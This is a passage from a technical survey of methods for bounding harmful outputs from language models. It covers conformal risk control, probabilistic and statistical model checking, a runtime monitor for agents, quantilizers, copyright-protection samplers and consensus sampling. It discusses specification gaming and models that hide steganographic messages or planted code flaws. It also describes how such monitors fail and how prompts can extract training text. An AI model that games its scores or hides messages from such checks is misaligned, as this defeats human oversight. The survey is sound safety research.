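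Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their main theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration prompts. They also describe more cautious bounds that hold for finite samples. Looking at the tail doesn't make rare harms easier to certify either. If each response is scored 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and fewer than 5 percent are harmful, the average score of the worst 5 percent is 20 times the harm rate.

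### Passing questions to another model

A system can hand doubtful cases to a more careful model instead of refusing. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a "Primary" model, chosen for helpfulness or low cost, with a "Guardian" chosen for safety or accuracy. The Primary scores a fixed list of possible answers, and the system keeps those within a margin λ of the top score. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian picks from the shortlist. The loss is the Guardian's top score on the full list minus its top score on the shortlist.

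Overman and Bayati tested the method with GPT-4.1 models on two question-answering benchmarks and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Calibration takes a few hundred examples. Lowering the limit requires a larger margin, and so more calls to the Guardian. At the same cost, the system was more accurate than one that sent questions to the Guardian at random. But the guarantee is about the Guardian's scores, so choosing a dangerous answer that the Guardian rates highly adds nothing to the loss.

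Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, extend the idea to a chain of three models, each of which either answers the question or passes it to the next. The loss is 1 if a model accepts its own wrong answer. Each stage gets a share of the total limit and must pass a test on its own set of labeled data, so a failed test identifies the stage at fault. With a total limit of 45 percent, all stages passed on three benchmarks of general knowledge, math and common sense. The method reduced accepted errors by 1.3 to 2 percentage points compared with a single calibration for the whole chain, and on one benchmark it also cut computing costs by 30 percent.

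A limit of 45 percent is very loose, and the loss doesn't count some wrong answers. If all three models have low confidence, the system still returns the answer with the highest confidence, and that answer counts as zero loss even if it is wrong. Users could therefore receive more wrong answers than the limit suggests.

### How often a system has to abstain

A guarantee can bound the average error over all questions or only over those the system answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong. The error rate is 2 percent over all questions but 20 percent over the questions answered. Conformal risk control usually bounds the first rate, but a user who has received an answer cares about the second.

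Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how often a system must abstain to keep the second figure below ε. Let μ be the model's average loss on all questions, and let the system answer a share $a$ of them. The answered questions contribute at most $\varepsilon a$ to μ, and the others at most $1-a$, because no loss exceeds 1. So $\mu\le\varepsilon a+(1-a)$, which gives

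$$1-a\ge\frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In a test of finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24, and one with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42. To keep the average loss on the inputs they answer within 10 percent, the models must abstain on at least 15.6 and 35.6 percent of inputs, respectively. If the limit applies to the average over all inputs, the minimum is the average loss minus the limit, $\mu-\varepsilon$, or 14 and 32 percent. On NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the average loss across five models was 0.80, so a system with that loss must abstain on at least 78 percent of the questions to meet the first kind of limit.

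These minimums assume a confidence score that identifies the worst outputs perfectly. If the score contains no information, the answers given are as error-prone as the ones withheld, so when μ is above ε the model can meet the limit only by answering no questions.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits between 5 and 20 percent. Kotte could certify 51 of them with Hoeffding's inequality and 80 with a betting method, which updates a running score much like the anytime-valid test for repeated runs. Most of the failures were on tasks where the model's average loss was far above the limit, so a better statistical bound could not have helped much. All these results also hold only if the calibration data come from the same source as the later questions. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the average loss was above the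 limit, the system exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases.

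## Probabilistic model checking of text generation

Repeated runs and conformal calibration use only a sampler's outputs and the judge's labels. A tester who can also read the model's token probabilities can calculate part of the harm probability by following branches of the output tree and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. This is a form of *probabilistic model checking*, which engineers developed to verify systems with random behavior, such as network protocols. The bounds have no error chance δ, because the calculation doesn't depend on a random sample. But a search can usually cover only a small part of the tree, and the bounds are wide when much of the probability lies in the unsearched part.

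### Text generation as a Markov chain

A *discrete-time Markov chain* has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$ in one step. For each $s$, these probabilities sum to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones.

A length-limited sampler fits this definition if each state consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that text. It would not fit if a state recorded only the latest token, because the probabilities after "can" depend on whether the previous word was "I" or "nobody". A finished output is a state that the chain never leaves. Until then, each step adds a token, so the chain can't return to an earlier state, and the states form a tree.

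Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994, is a language for stating properties of such chains. The property "harm is reached with probability at most 0.01" becomes

$$\mathcal P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,\mathrm F\ \textit{harm}\,]$$

Here *harm* is a label that the judge attaches to states, and F means "eventually". The operator G means "always", so $\mathcal P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathrm G\ \neg\textit{harm}]$ is the same claim written in terms of avoiding harm. With a third operator, "until", a developer can put requirements on the order of events, such as that with probability at least 0.99, an agent runs no commands until it has received approval.

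To check the property, a program starts from the ends of the tree. It gives the value 1 to every state with the label *harm* and 0 to every finished output without it. Any other state gets the average value of its successors, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,V(s')$$

This is *backward induction*, and the value of the starting state is the harm probability. Suppose the replies in the toy model that answers a request for help stealing a password continue as follows.

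| Text so far | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I can | harmful reply 0.5, harmless reply 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I can't | harmless reply 1 | 0 |
| I | "can" 0.04, "can't" 0.96 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Sorry | harmful reply 0.001, harmless reply 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Sure | harmful reply 0.9, harmless reply 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (start) | "Sorry" 0.7297, "I" 0.2685, "Sure" 0.0018 | 0.0077 |

The harm probability is 0.0077, so the property holds. About 70 percent of it comes from replies that begin with "I", so top-2 truncation, which removes "Sure", would lower it only to 0.0061.

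For this property, backward induction gives the same answer as adding up the probabilities of all harmful outputs. It visits each state once, so it is fast after the tree is built. Building the tree takes much longer, because the model must compute the token probabilities for every prefix.

### The probability that a search leaves out

A complete tree has far too many outputs to list, so practical tools truncate it. A common rule keeps the most likely tokens at each prefix until their probabilities add up to a chosen share α or there are $k$ of them. The remaining probability goes to a single "unknown" state, which the chain never leaves. The probability of ending there is the *unknown mass*.

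Suppose the search finds harmful outputs with a total probability of 0.03 and harmless ones with a total of 0.90. The unknown mass is 0.07, so the harm probability is between 0.03, if none of the unknown outputs is harmful, and 0.10, if all of them are. This refutes a claim that the harm probability is at most 0.01 and confirms that it is at most 0.10, but it doesn't settle whether it is at most 0.05.

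A tester could instead drop the unknown outputs and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This would give a single figure, $0.03/0.93 = 0.032$, and hide the uncertainty. The tester would also be assuming that the unknown outputs are harmful about as often as the known ones, which is a poor assumption for a model that usually refuses, because its harmful replies tend to begin with unlikely tokens, such as "Sure" in the toy model. Rescaling is correct only if the deployed sampler uses the same truncation, since users then never receive the unknown outputs.

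The unknown mass grows quickly with length. A search that keeps 95 percent of the probability at each step has $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7 percent, left after 50 steps. The interval for the harm probability is then at least 92 percentage points wide. To keep 90 percent of the probability over 200 steps, the search would have to keep 99.95 percent at each step. That usually means following more tokens per step, and even three per step give $7 \times 10^{23}$ paths after 50 steps.

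*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that builds truncated trees of this kind and passes them to Storm, a standard model-checking program. The user supplies a function that turns each text into a whole number, such as the number of male words minus the number of female words, or a score for similarity to a protected text. PCTL properties can refer to that number.

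Truncation looks reasonable for a single step. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens had more than 90 percent of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models. But the lost probability adds up even in short outputs. Gross and colleagues used Mistral 7B to generate five more tokens after the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and $k$ = 15. The tree had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and about seven more to check. The text leaned male with probability 0.0365 and female with probability 0.0030.

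With α = 0.8, five steps can lose up to 67 percent of the probability, or more if the limit of 15 tokens takes effect first. The true probability could therefore be as high as 0.71 for a male lean and 0.68 for a female lean. The results are exact for the truncated process, as Gross and colleagues claim, but they don't prove which way the full sampler leans.

Their test for copying is more informative because it found a large probability. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma 7B closely reproduced the original text over the next five tokens with probability 0.33. The unknown outputs can only add to this figure, so the probability for the full sampler is at least 0.33.

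### What 100 percent test accuracy leaves open

The unknown mass matters most when other tests look perfect. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small language model that plans how to manufacture parts. The model takes six features of a part, such as its shape and surface finish, and outputs a sequence of operations. One rule is that each sequence must start with exactly one operation that shapes the part, followed by any cutting and then any finishing. The model's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1 and 70 percent of the data.

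The search followed every token with a probability of at least 0.5 percent, for up to 20 tokens. It dropped any path whose total probability fell below one in 10,000. The table shows results for four versions.

| Share of data used in training | Test accuracy | Average unknown mass | Parts with correct order proved at least 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
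| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

The test accuracy describes greedy decoding, which produces one plan per part. With sampling, the version trained on 15 percent of the data has an average probability of 9.3 percent of producing a plan that the search didn't examine. The search found no plan with its operations in the wrong order, so the average probability of such a plan is between 0 and 9.3 percent. Test accuracy of 100 percent would be consistent with either end of that range.

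None of these four searches found any violations, so the last column rises only because the unknown mass falls. It doesn't show that more training reduced violations. Spieker and colleagues identify 30 percent as the smallest share of training data at which the ordering rule holds across the population. More precisely, it is the smallest share at which their search could prove that the rule holds for at least 90 percent of parts.

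A tester can reduce the unknown mass by expanding the most probable cut branches. Five rounds of expansion on 50 parts lowered the median unknown mass from 9.0 to 6.7 percent for the 15 percent version. For the version trained on 1 percent of the data, which spreads its probability over many plans, it fell only from 92.9 to 91.9 percent. Lowering the cutoff for each token also has limited effect. For the 70 percent version, a cutoff of 0.01 percent still left an unknown mass of 1.9 percent. Spieker and colleagues attribute this remainder to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely, but the search did not examine them.

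When a search finds violations, a standard shortest-path algorithm can identify the most likely one, because maximizing a product of probabilities is the same as minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms. For one part, the 1 percent version had a 0.35 percent chance of writing a particular plan that began with grinding, a finishing operation. An engineer can see what went wrong by reading such a plan, but not from the probability alone.

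Spieker and colleagues then applied the method to a larger model that writes molecules as strings of text. A chemistry program checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule. The trees averaged 13,150 states and took about nine minutes each to build and check. For the 90 prompts where the search found at least one possible molecule, complete strings accounted for an average of 24.8 percent of the total probability, and possible molecules for 8.4 percent. About two-thirds of the probability of complete strings therefore went to impossible molecules. But the search left about three-quarters of the total probability unresolved, so the true average for possible molecules could be anywhere from 8 to 84 percent. The search found no possible molecules for the other 110 prompts, but the model might still write some.

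### Harmful branches beside a refusal

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) used truncated trees to look for harmful replies. They gave 100 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open-weight models. Under greedy decoding, none of the models produced a harmful reply. The total probability of the harmful branches in their trees was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. Greedy decoding can't detect this difference because it follows only one branch.

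Ordinary sampling would also have revealed Mistral's harmful replies. If 0.211 is the average over the requests, sampling one reply to each would give about 21 harmful replies. The result is therefore a strong argument against testing with greedy decoding alone, but a much weaker argument for building trees.

The lower figures are harder to interpret. The trees ended after eight tokens, so the judge, itself a language model, was given only the opening of each reply, which can look harmless even if the full reply is not. The trees also kept at most two tokens at each step. If the two most likely tokens had 90 percent of the probability at every step, the trees would leave out 57 percent of the total probability after eight steps. Llama's 0.002 would then be a lower bound, and the upper bound would be almost 0.6.

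Kapoor and colleagues found that, among prompts that included jailbreaks, those with more harmful mass in the tree also tended to produce harm more often in independently sampled replies. Testers can therefore use the measure to decide which prompts to examine first, even where it gives no useful upper bound.

### Proving that harm is possible

A search that only needs a lower bound on the probability of harm can explore wherever harm seems likely, without having to follow the most likely tokens, because the total probability of any harmful outputs it finds can't exceed the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues search this way for harms too rare for sampling to find.

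They first use a model without safety training to collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt. They average the tested model's internal activations over each group and take the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. The search repeatedly extends the prefix with the best score, which combines the prefix's probability with how closely its activations match that direction. Whenever the judge labels a prefix harmful, the search adds that prefix's probability to the bound and stops extending the prefix. This is valid because they require every continuation of a harmful prefix to count as harmful. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still correct.

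In one test, they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and used a list of three chemical names as the judge. The model's output was sampled at temperature 1 with top-10 truncation. Sampling and tree search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 complete runs. None of the sampled runs was harmful, so the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the harm probability ran from 0 to 0.264. The tree search proved a lower bound of $2.27 \times 10^{-14}$, or about one in 44 trillion.

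A sampler without truncation gives every possible text some probability, so a positive lower bound would be unsurprising. Here, the search found a harmful reply that can still occur under top-10 truncation, and developers can use it as an example in further training. The bound is far too small to show that the model is dangerous in practice, because the true probability of harm could be close to one in 44 trillion, though it could also be one in five.

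When harm is common, sampling gives much better lower bounds. In another test, which asked Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank, 8.6 percent of the sampled replies contained a word from the judge's list. The sampling interval ran from 0.024 to 0.207, while tree search with the same budget proved a lower bound of only $4.18 \times 10^{-9}$. The sampling bound is almost six million times higher but, unlike the tree search bound, has a small chance of being wrong.

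A lower bound on the harm probability can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. A bound of 0.03 rules out a harm probability of 0.01 or less. A bound of zero, or of one in 44 trillion, is consistent with any higher harm probability, because the unsearched part of the tree may contain harmful outputs. To prove that the harm probability is at most 0.01, the search would have to find *harmless* outputs with a total probability of at least 0.99.

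Finding enough harmless outputs takes much longer than finding harmful ones. Once a prefix is judged harmful, so are all its continuations, but a harmless prefix may still lead to harm, so the search has to follow it to the end of every reply. If each complete reply has a probability of about 7 in ten billion, as in the earlier example of a 200-token reply, the search would need about 1.4 billion harmless replies to reach a total probability of 0.99. With sampling, 299 runs without harm are enough to show that the harm probability is at most 0.01, with a 5 percent chance of error.

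### Checking sampled paths

*Statistical model checking* combines the language of model checking with sampling. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes a program that runs the system many times, checks whether each run satisfies a property, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the probability of satisfying it is above a threshold. The simplest case is testing a sampler for harm by running it repeatedly. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works for models that outsiders can reach only through a paid service.

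Because no test can settle cases very close to the threshold, the tester picks a range around it, the *indifference region*, in which either answer is acceptable. Suppose the test should decide whether the harm probability is at most 0.005 or at least 0.02. After $n$ runs with $h$ harmful outputs, the tester calculates how much more likely these results are if the harm probability is 0.02 than if it is 0.005:

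$$R=\left(\frac{0.02}{0.005}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.98}{0.995}\right)^{n-h}$$

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates $R$ after every run and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. With limits of 19 and 1/19, the chances of the two possible errors add up to at most 10 percent. If there are no harmful outputs, the test accepts the lower figure after 194 runs. Each harmful output adds about 92 runs to that number, and if the first three outputs are all harmful, the test accepts the higher figure. The anytime-valid test for repeated runs can only confirm that a model is below its threshold, but Wald's test can also stop early in favor of the higher figure.

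Legay and Delahaye point out that a finite run must be enough to determine whether the property holds, and that the behavior must be purely random. The first requirement is another reason to cap an agent's total number of steps. The second means that if an attacker chooses the prompt, there is no single probability to estimate until the tester fixes the prompt or a distribution of prompts.

Testing a property that contains another probability takes many samples. For example, a developer might want 99 percent of replies to never reach a point where the chance of harm is above 10 percent. To check one reply, the tester has to sample many continuations from every prefix in it. With 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each and 300 continuations per prefix, the test takes 60 million runs. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of runs again.

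### Chains built from an agent's logs

A program can calculate token probabilities, but nobody can calculate in the same way how a website, a computer or a household will respond to an agent's actions. Researchers can instead estimate a Markov chain from records of the agent's behavior. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, uses such a chain to warn of trouble before it happens.

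One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert picks a few yes-or-no questions: is the stove on, is the robot in the kitchen, and has it been away too long? The answers define the state, so three questions give at most eight states. The program counts the moves between states in the logs. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 moves from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", so that move gets a probability of 16.85 percent. As the robot works, a model checker calculates the chance that it will stay safe from its current state. If this chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

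In simulated household tasks, an agent that used GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of runs and completed 59.4 percent of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the predicted chance of safety fell below 90 percent reduced unsafe behavior to 2.6 percent, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4 percent. Issuing warnings instead reduced unsafe behavior by about two-thirds, to 14.1 percent, and task completion fell only to 47.7 percent.

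These results show that the monitor is useful in the tested tasks, but not that its probabilities are accurate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated how many recorded runs would bring the estimates within 0.1 of the true values with 95 percent confidence. The number ranged from 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks, but the experiments used 30 runs for each task. In a driving simulator, where they also used 30 runs, the monitor raised no false alarms when it intervened at an estimated chance of safety below 30 percent. When the threshold was 50 percent, it raised false alarms in three-quarters of the safe test scenarios.

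More logs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct a bad choice of questions. Each state in a chain of text prefixes contains everything that affects the next token, but in a chain built from logs, the expert assumes that the answers to a few questions contain everything relevant. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in this assumption.

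Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. If the user has just called it away, it leaves the stove unattended for too long 80 percent of the time, and otherwise 5 percent of the time. None of the questions is about calls, and half the logged runs include one, so the chain predicts danger with probability 42.5 percent whether or not the user has called. A monitor that intervenes when the predicted chance of safety is below 50 percent would do nothing even after a call, because the chain puts that chance at 57.5 percent when it is actually 20 percent. Even a thousand times more logs would only make the 42.5 percent estimate more precise.

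The expert could add a question about calls, but each new question can double the number of states, and estimating the extra moves takes more logs. If each state recorded the agent's whole history, the assumption would be true, but almost every state would appear in the logs only once.

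## Sampling rules that carry their own bound

A developer can build a limit on harm into the rule that picks the output, rather than try to measure or reduce the harm of an existing sampler, as repeated runs, calibrated filters and tree search do. The limit requires a second sampler, the *reference*, which the developer has some reason to trust, such as a model that imitates ordinary human behavior. If the deployed sampler never gives an output more than $k$ times the probability that the reference gives it, it can't do harm more than $k$ times as often as the reference. We call $k$ the deployed sampler's *ratio bound*.

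### One inequality for every definition of harm

Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the deployed sampler gives output $y$ for the prompt $x$, and $P_0(y\mid x)$ the probability that the reference does. The ratio bound means that $P(y\mid x)\le k\,P_0(y\mid x)$ for every $y$. For any set $H$ of harmful outputs, adding up these inequalities gives

$$P(H\mid x)=\sum_{y\in H}P(y\mid x)\le k\sum_{y\in H}P_0(y\mid x)=k\,P_0(H\mid x)$$

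The proof does not require a judge, because $H$ can be any set, including outputs that nobody could recognize as harmful, such as code with a well-hidden flaw. If harms differ in size, the same argument shows that the expected damage is at most $k$ times the reference's. No weaker condition on $P$ would guarantee the bound for every definition of harm, because if the sampler gave a single output more than $k$ times its reference probability, the inequality would fail for the set that contains only that output.

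A rule that always picks the top-scoring output has no useful ratio bound. It gives that output probability 1, so $k$ must be at least $1/P_0(y\mid x)$. For a 200-token reply with a reference probability of 7 in ten billion, $k$ must be at least about 1.4 billion. If the reference never produces the reply, no finite $k$ works. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a rule has no limit on its worst-case loss if it ever picks an action that the reference never picks. When actions vary continuously, like steering angles, this applies even to a rule that picks the action with the best mix of high score and similarity to human behavior.

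The guarantee therefore depends on the sampler spreading its choice over many outputs. The outputs it can choose have a total probability of 1 under the sampler, so by the inequality their total probability under the reference is at least $1/k$. If the ratio bound is 100, those outputs must have a total reference probability of at least 1 percent.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring few percent of what the reference would do (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

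The quantilizer ranks all outputs by score and keeps them from the top down until their total reference probability reaches a chosen fraction $q$. It then samples from these in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each kept output has probability $P_0(y\mid x)/q$, or less if it straddles the cutoff, so the ratio bound is $1/q$.

Suppose a trading program is meant to make money, and its reference imitates human traders, whose orders crash the market one time in a million. With $q=0.01$, the program's orders crash the market at most one time in 10,000. The rate reaches this limit if all the orders that crash the market are among the most profitable 1 percent. A program that always placed the most profitable order would crash the market every time if that order did so.

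No rule with the same ratio bound has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The bound limits each output's probability to $1/q$ times its reference probability, and the quantilizer gives that maximum to the highest-scoring outputs until no probability is left.

For language models, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple substitute for ranking every possible text, which is impossible. The system draws several samples and returns the one with the highest score. With $n$ draws, the ratio bound is $n$, because a text can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most $n$ times its reference probability. The best of 100 samples therefore has the same ratio bound as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$, but its average rank is slightly lower, at the 99.0th percentile of the reference's outputs instead of the 99.5th. With one draw, the system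 is exactly as safe as the reference and no more capable. If the reference imitates a random good person, for example, the system is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score left out part of what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a program could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. Carey trained neural networks on the top-scoring fraction of human play. These networks did better than score-maximizing programs on all three tasks by the designer's own measure. But a quantilizer clearly beat a network that imitated all the human play on only one task, which involved a hopping robot, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. A network trained this way only approximates a quantilizer, so the ratio bound doesn't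 strictly apply to it.

The ratio bound limits harm but not the balance of harm and benefit. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary actions turn out very well and another 1 percent turn out equally badly, for reasons the score doesn't capture. These gains and losses cancel on average under the reference distribution, but a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ might pick only the bad actions. Carey proves that if the unscored gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

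### A reference that has never seen the text

For copyright, a model that was never trained on a novel is a trustworthy reference, because it could reproduce a long passage from the novel only by accident. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) calls a model *near access-free* if, for every copyrighted work in its training data, it has a small ratio bound against a model trained without that work. The paper measures the bound in bits, so ten bits is a factor of 1,024. If the reference would reproduce the passage with probability $10^{-50}$, a model with a ten-bit bound would reproduce it with probability at most about $10^{-47}$. The reference doesn't need testing, because the argument for its safety comes from how it was trained.

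Training a separate reference for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined sampler gives each text a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\min(q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\min(q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x))$$

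The number $Z$ is the *overlap* of the two models. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. The smaller probability is never above either model's own, so the ratio bound against both is $1/Z$.

Suppose the two models each recite a different memorized text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Their overlap is 1/2, so the ratio bound is 2. The combined sampler never recites either text, because the model that didn't memorize it gives it probability zero.

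Sampling from this formula directly is hard for long texts. A more practical version draws a text from any model, such as one trained on all the data, and accepts it only if its probability under that model is at most $2^b$ times its probability under each half-data model. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a share $\nu$ of the texts it draws, the ratio bound is $2^b/\nu$. Setting $2^b$ to the median ratio makes $\nu$ equal to 1/2, so the rejections only double the bound.

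If a user pastes a copyrighted passage into the prompt and asks for a copy, even a model that was not trained on the passage will reproduce it. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still let users copy training data word for word. In one example, the prompt describes only the ideas of a work, which copyright doesn't protect. The minimum rule can fail on such a prompt when the two models' distributions barely overlap. If one model always outputs the work and the other spreads its probability evenly over all texts, the work is the only text both models can produce, so the combined sampler always outputs it. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the ratio bound is as large as the number of possible texts.

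Cohen's other example uses many prompts, each of which reveals a few bits. Suppose a user asks for the bits of a stored text one at a time. A reference trained without the text gives the correct bit probability 1/2, so a model that always answers correctly has a ratio bound of only 2 on every prompt. After 8,000 prompts, the user has 1,000 characters of the text.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

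An attacker can choose a prompt on which the reference behaves badly. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this by using a reference that is never given the prompt. They want to keep a chatbot on one subject, such as medicine. The reference, which they call a guide, is a small language model trained only on texts about that subject.

Their method, VALID, draws a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens from a large model $L$. It accepts the reply if

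$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{cN}G(y)$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability and $c$ is a number that the operator chooses. After $T$ rejections, it declines to answer. Each draw returns a particular reply with probability at most $2^{cN}G(y)$, so the whole procedure returns it with probability at most $T\,2^{cN}G(y)$. The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so no jailbreak can raise it.

In a medical test, the large model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. With $c$ set so that every off-topic reply in a test set had a bound of at most one in 100,000, VALID rejected 15 percent of correct medical replies. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent. With a bound of one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7 percent.

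These bounds apply to each single reply, not to the total probability of going off topic. Almost any single reply is rare anyway. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all off-topic texts, so they report the largest bound in a finite test set. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second could tolerate about one off-topic reply from the set per year if it used a bound of one in a billion. That would be right for a set of one reply, since the service handles about 315 million requests a year. If the set contained 10,000 replies, the bounds would allow about 3,000 off-topic replies a year.

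The allowed ratio also grows with length. VALID was best at separating medical from off-topic texts with $c=5.35$, which allows a factor of about 41 per token, or $10^{161}$ for 100 tokens. The bound on a single off-topic reply can still be small, because the guide gives such a reply an even smaller probability. But the guide's probability for a reply doesn't depend on the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file taxes but a bad answer to how often to shower, and a tax chatbot's guide would accept it in both cases. Emde and colleagues also warn that a small guide often can't distinguish a statement from its opposite, so the method can keep a model on topic but probably can't make its advice safe.

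### Agreement among several models

A developer may have several models and believe that most are safe without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the copyright method to this case. Their algorithm takes $n$ models, a number $s$ of models that the developer assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. Each round has three steps:

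1. Pick one of the $n$ models at random and sample an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $n$ models gives this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all $n$.

If no round accepts an output, the algorithm abstains. The table shows two possible outputs with three models, and the developer assumes that two of the models are safe.

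| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 92% |
| Program with a planted flaw | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 6 in a billion |

Model C writes the flawed program half the time, but the other models would almost never write it, so the algorithm almost always rejects it without anyone having to find the flaw.

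The proof starts with a single round, in which the chance of drawing an output is its average probability over all $n$ models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, which is at most the average over any $s$ models, including the safe ones. Over $R$ rounds, the algorithm therefore has a ratio bound of $R$ against a reference that picks one of the safe models at random. If the safe models have an average harm probability of one in a million and $R$ is 5, the algorithm's harm probability is at most 5 in a million, whatever the other models output.

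The method is intended for harms that inspection can't reveal. One is steganography, the hiding of a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or image, which can be provably undetectable from the output alone. Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With 30 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the rate of hidden numbers extends to 12 percent. The other two sources were the same model and so agreed completely, which is the easiest case.

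### When safe models disagree

If each round returns an output with probability $Z$, the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability $(1-Z)^R$. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, $Z$ is at least 0.1. It may then take 44 rounds to bring the chance of abstention below 1 percent, which also raises the ratio bound to 44. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method with a lower worst-case ratio bound abstains less often.

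The overlap between models can be far smaller for long texts. Suppose two safe models write the same content, but a reply contains 20 words with both a British and an American spelling. One model uses the British spelling 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, each choosing independently for every word. The overlap is 0.2 for one word but about 8 in a million for all 20. If a third model has no overlap with either, it takes about 176,000 rounds to have an even chance of getting an answer, and the ratio bound rises to the same number.

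If each model picks one spelling at the start and keeps to it, the overlap stays at 0.2 however long the text is. Kalai and colleagues make this point about punctuation, and expect more overlap for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. They also suggest training models to stay close to a small common model. But in experiments by Vyas and colleagues, even models trained in the same way had little overlap on long texts.

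A variant from December 2025 never abstains. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), the algorithm remembers every rejected output. If all $R$ rounds fail, it makes a shortlist of up to $s$ outputs that came closest to acceptance. It then returns the one with the largest total when it adds up that output's $n-s$ highest probabilities. If $\mu$ is the average harm probability of the safe models and $\rho$ is the chance that this last step returns something harmful, the total harm probability is at most

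$$R\mu+(1-Z)^R\rho$$

The paper treats the second term as negligible for large enough $R$, but this requires substantial overlap. With the 20 spellings and ten rounds, $(1-Z)^R$ is 0.99996, so nearly all the risk depends on the last step.

That step can also favor a malicious model. Suppose there are three models and two rounds, the two safe models have almost no overlap, and the third always writes the same harmful text. Both drafts are rejected and both make the shortlist. If the harmful text is one of them, it is chosen, because the third model gives it probability 1. This happens with probability $1-(2/3)^2$, or 56 percent, compared with a third of the time if a model were picked at random. The original algorithm would almost always abstain. The variant was safer than the original in the paper's experiments, but its formula gives no protection in this case.

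### A reference that is itself harmful

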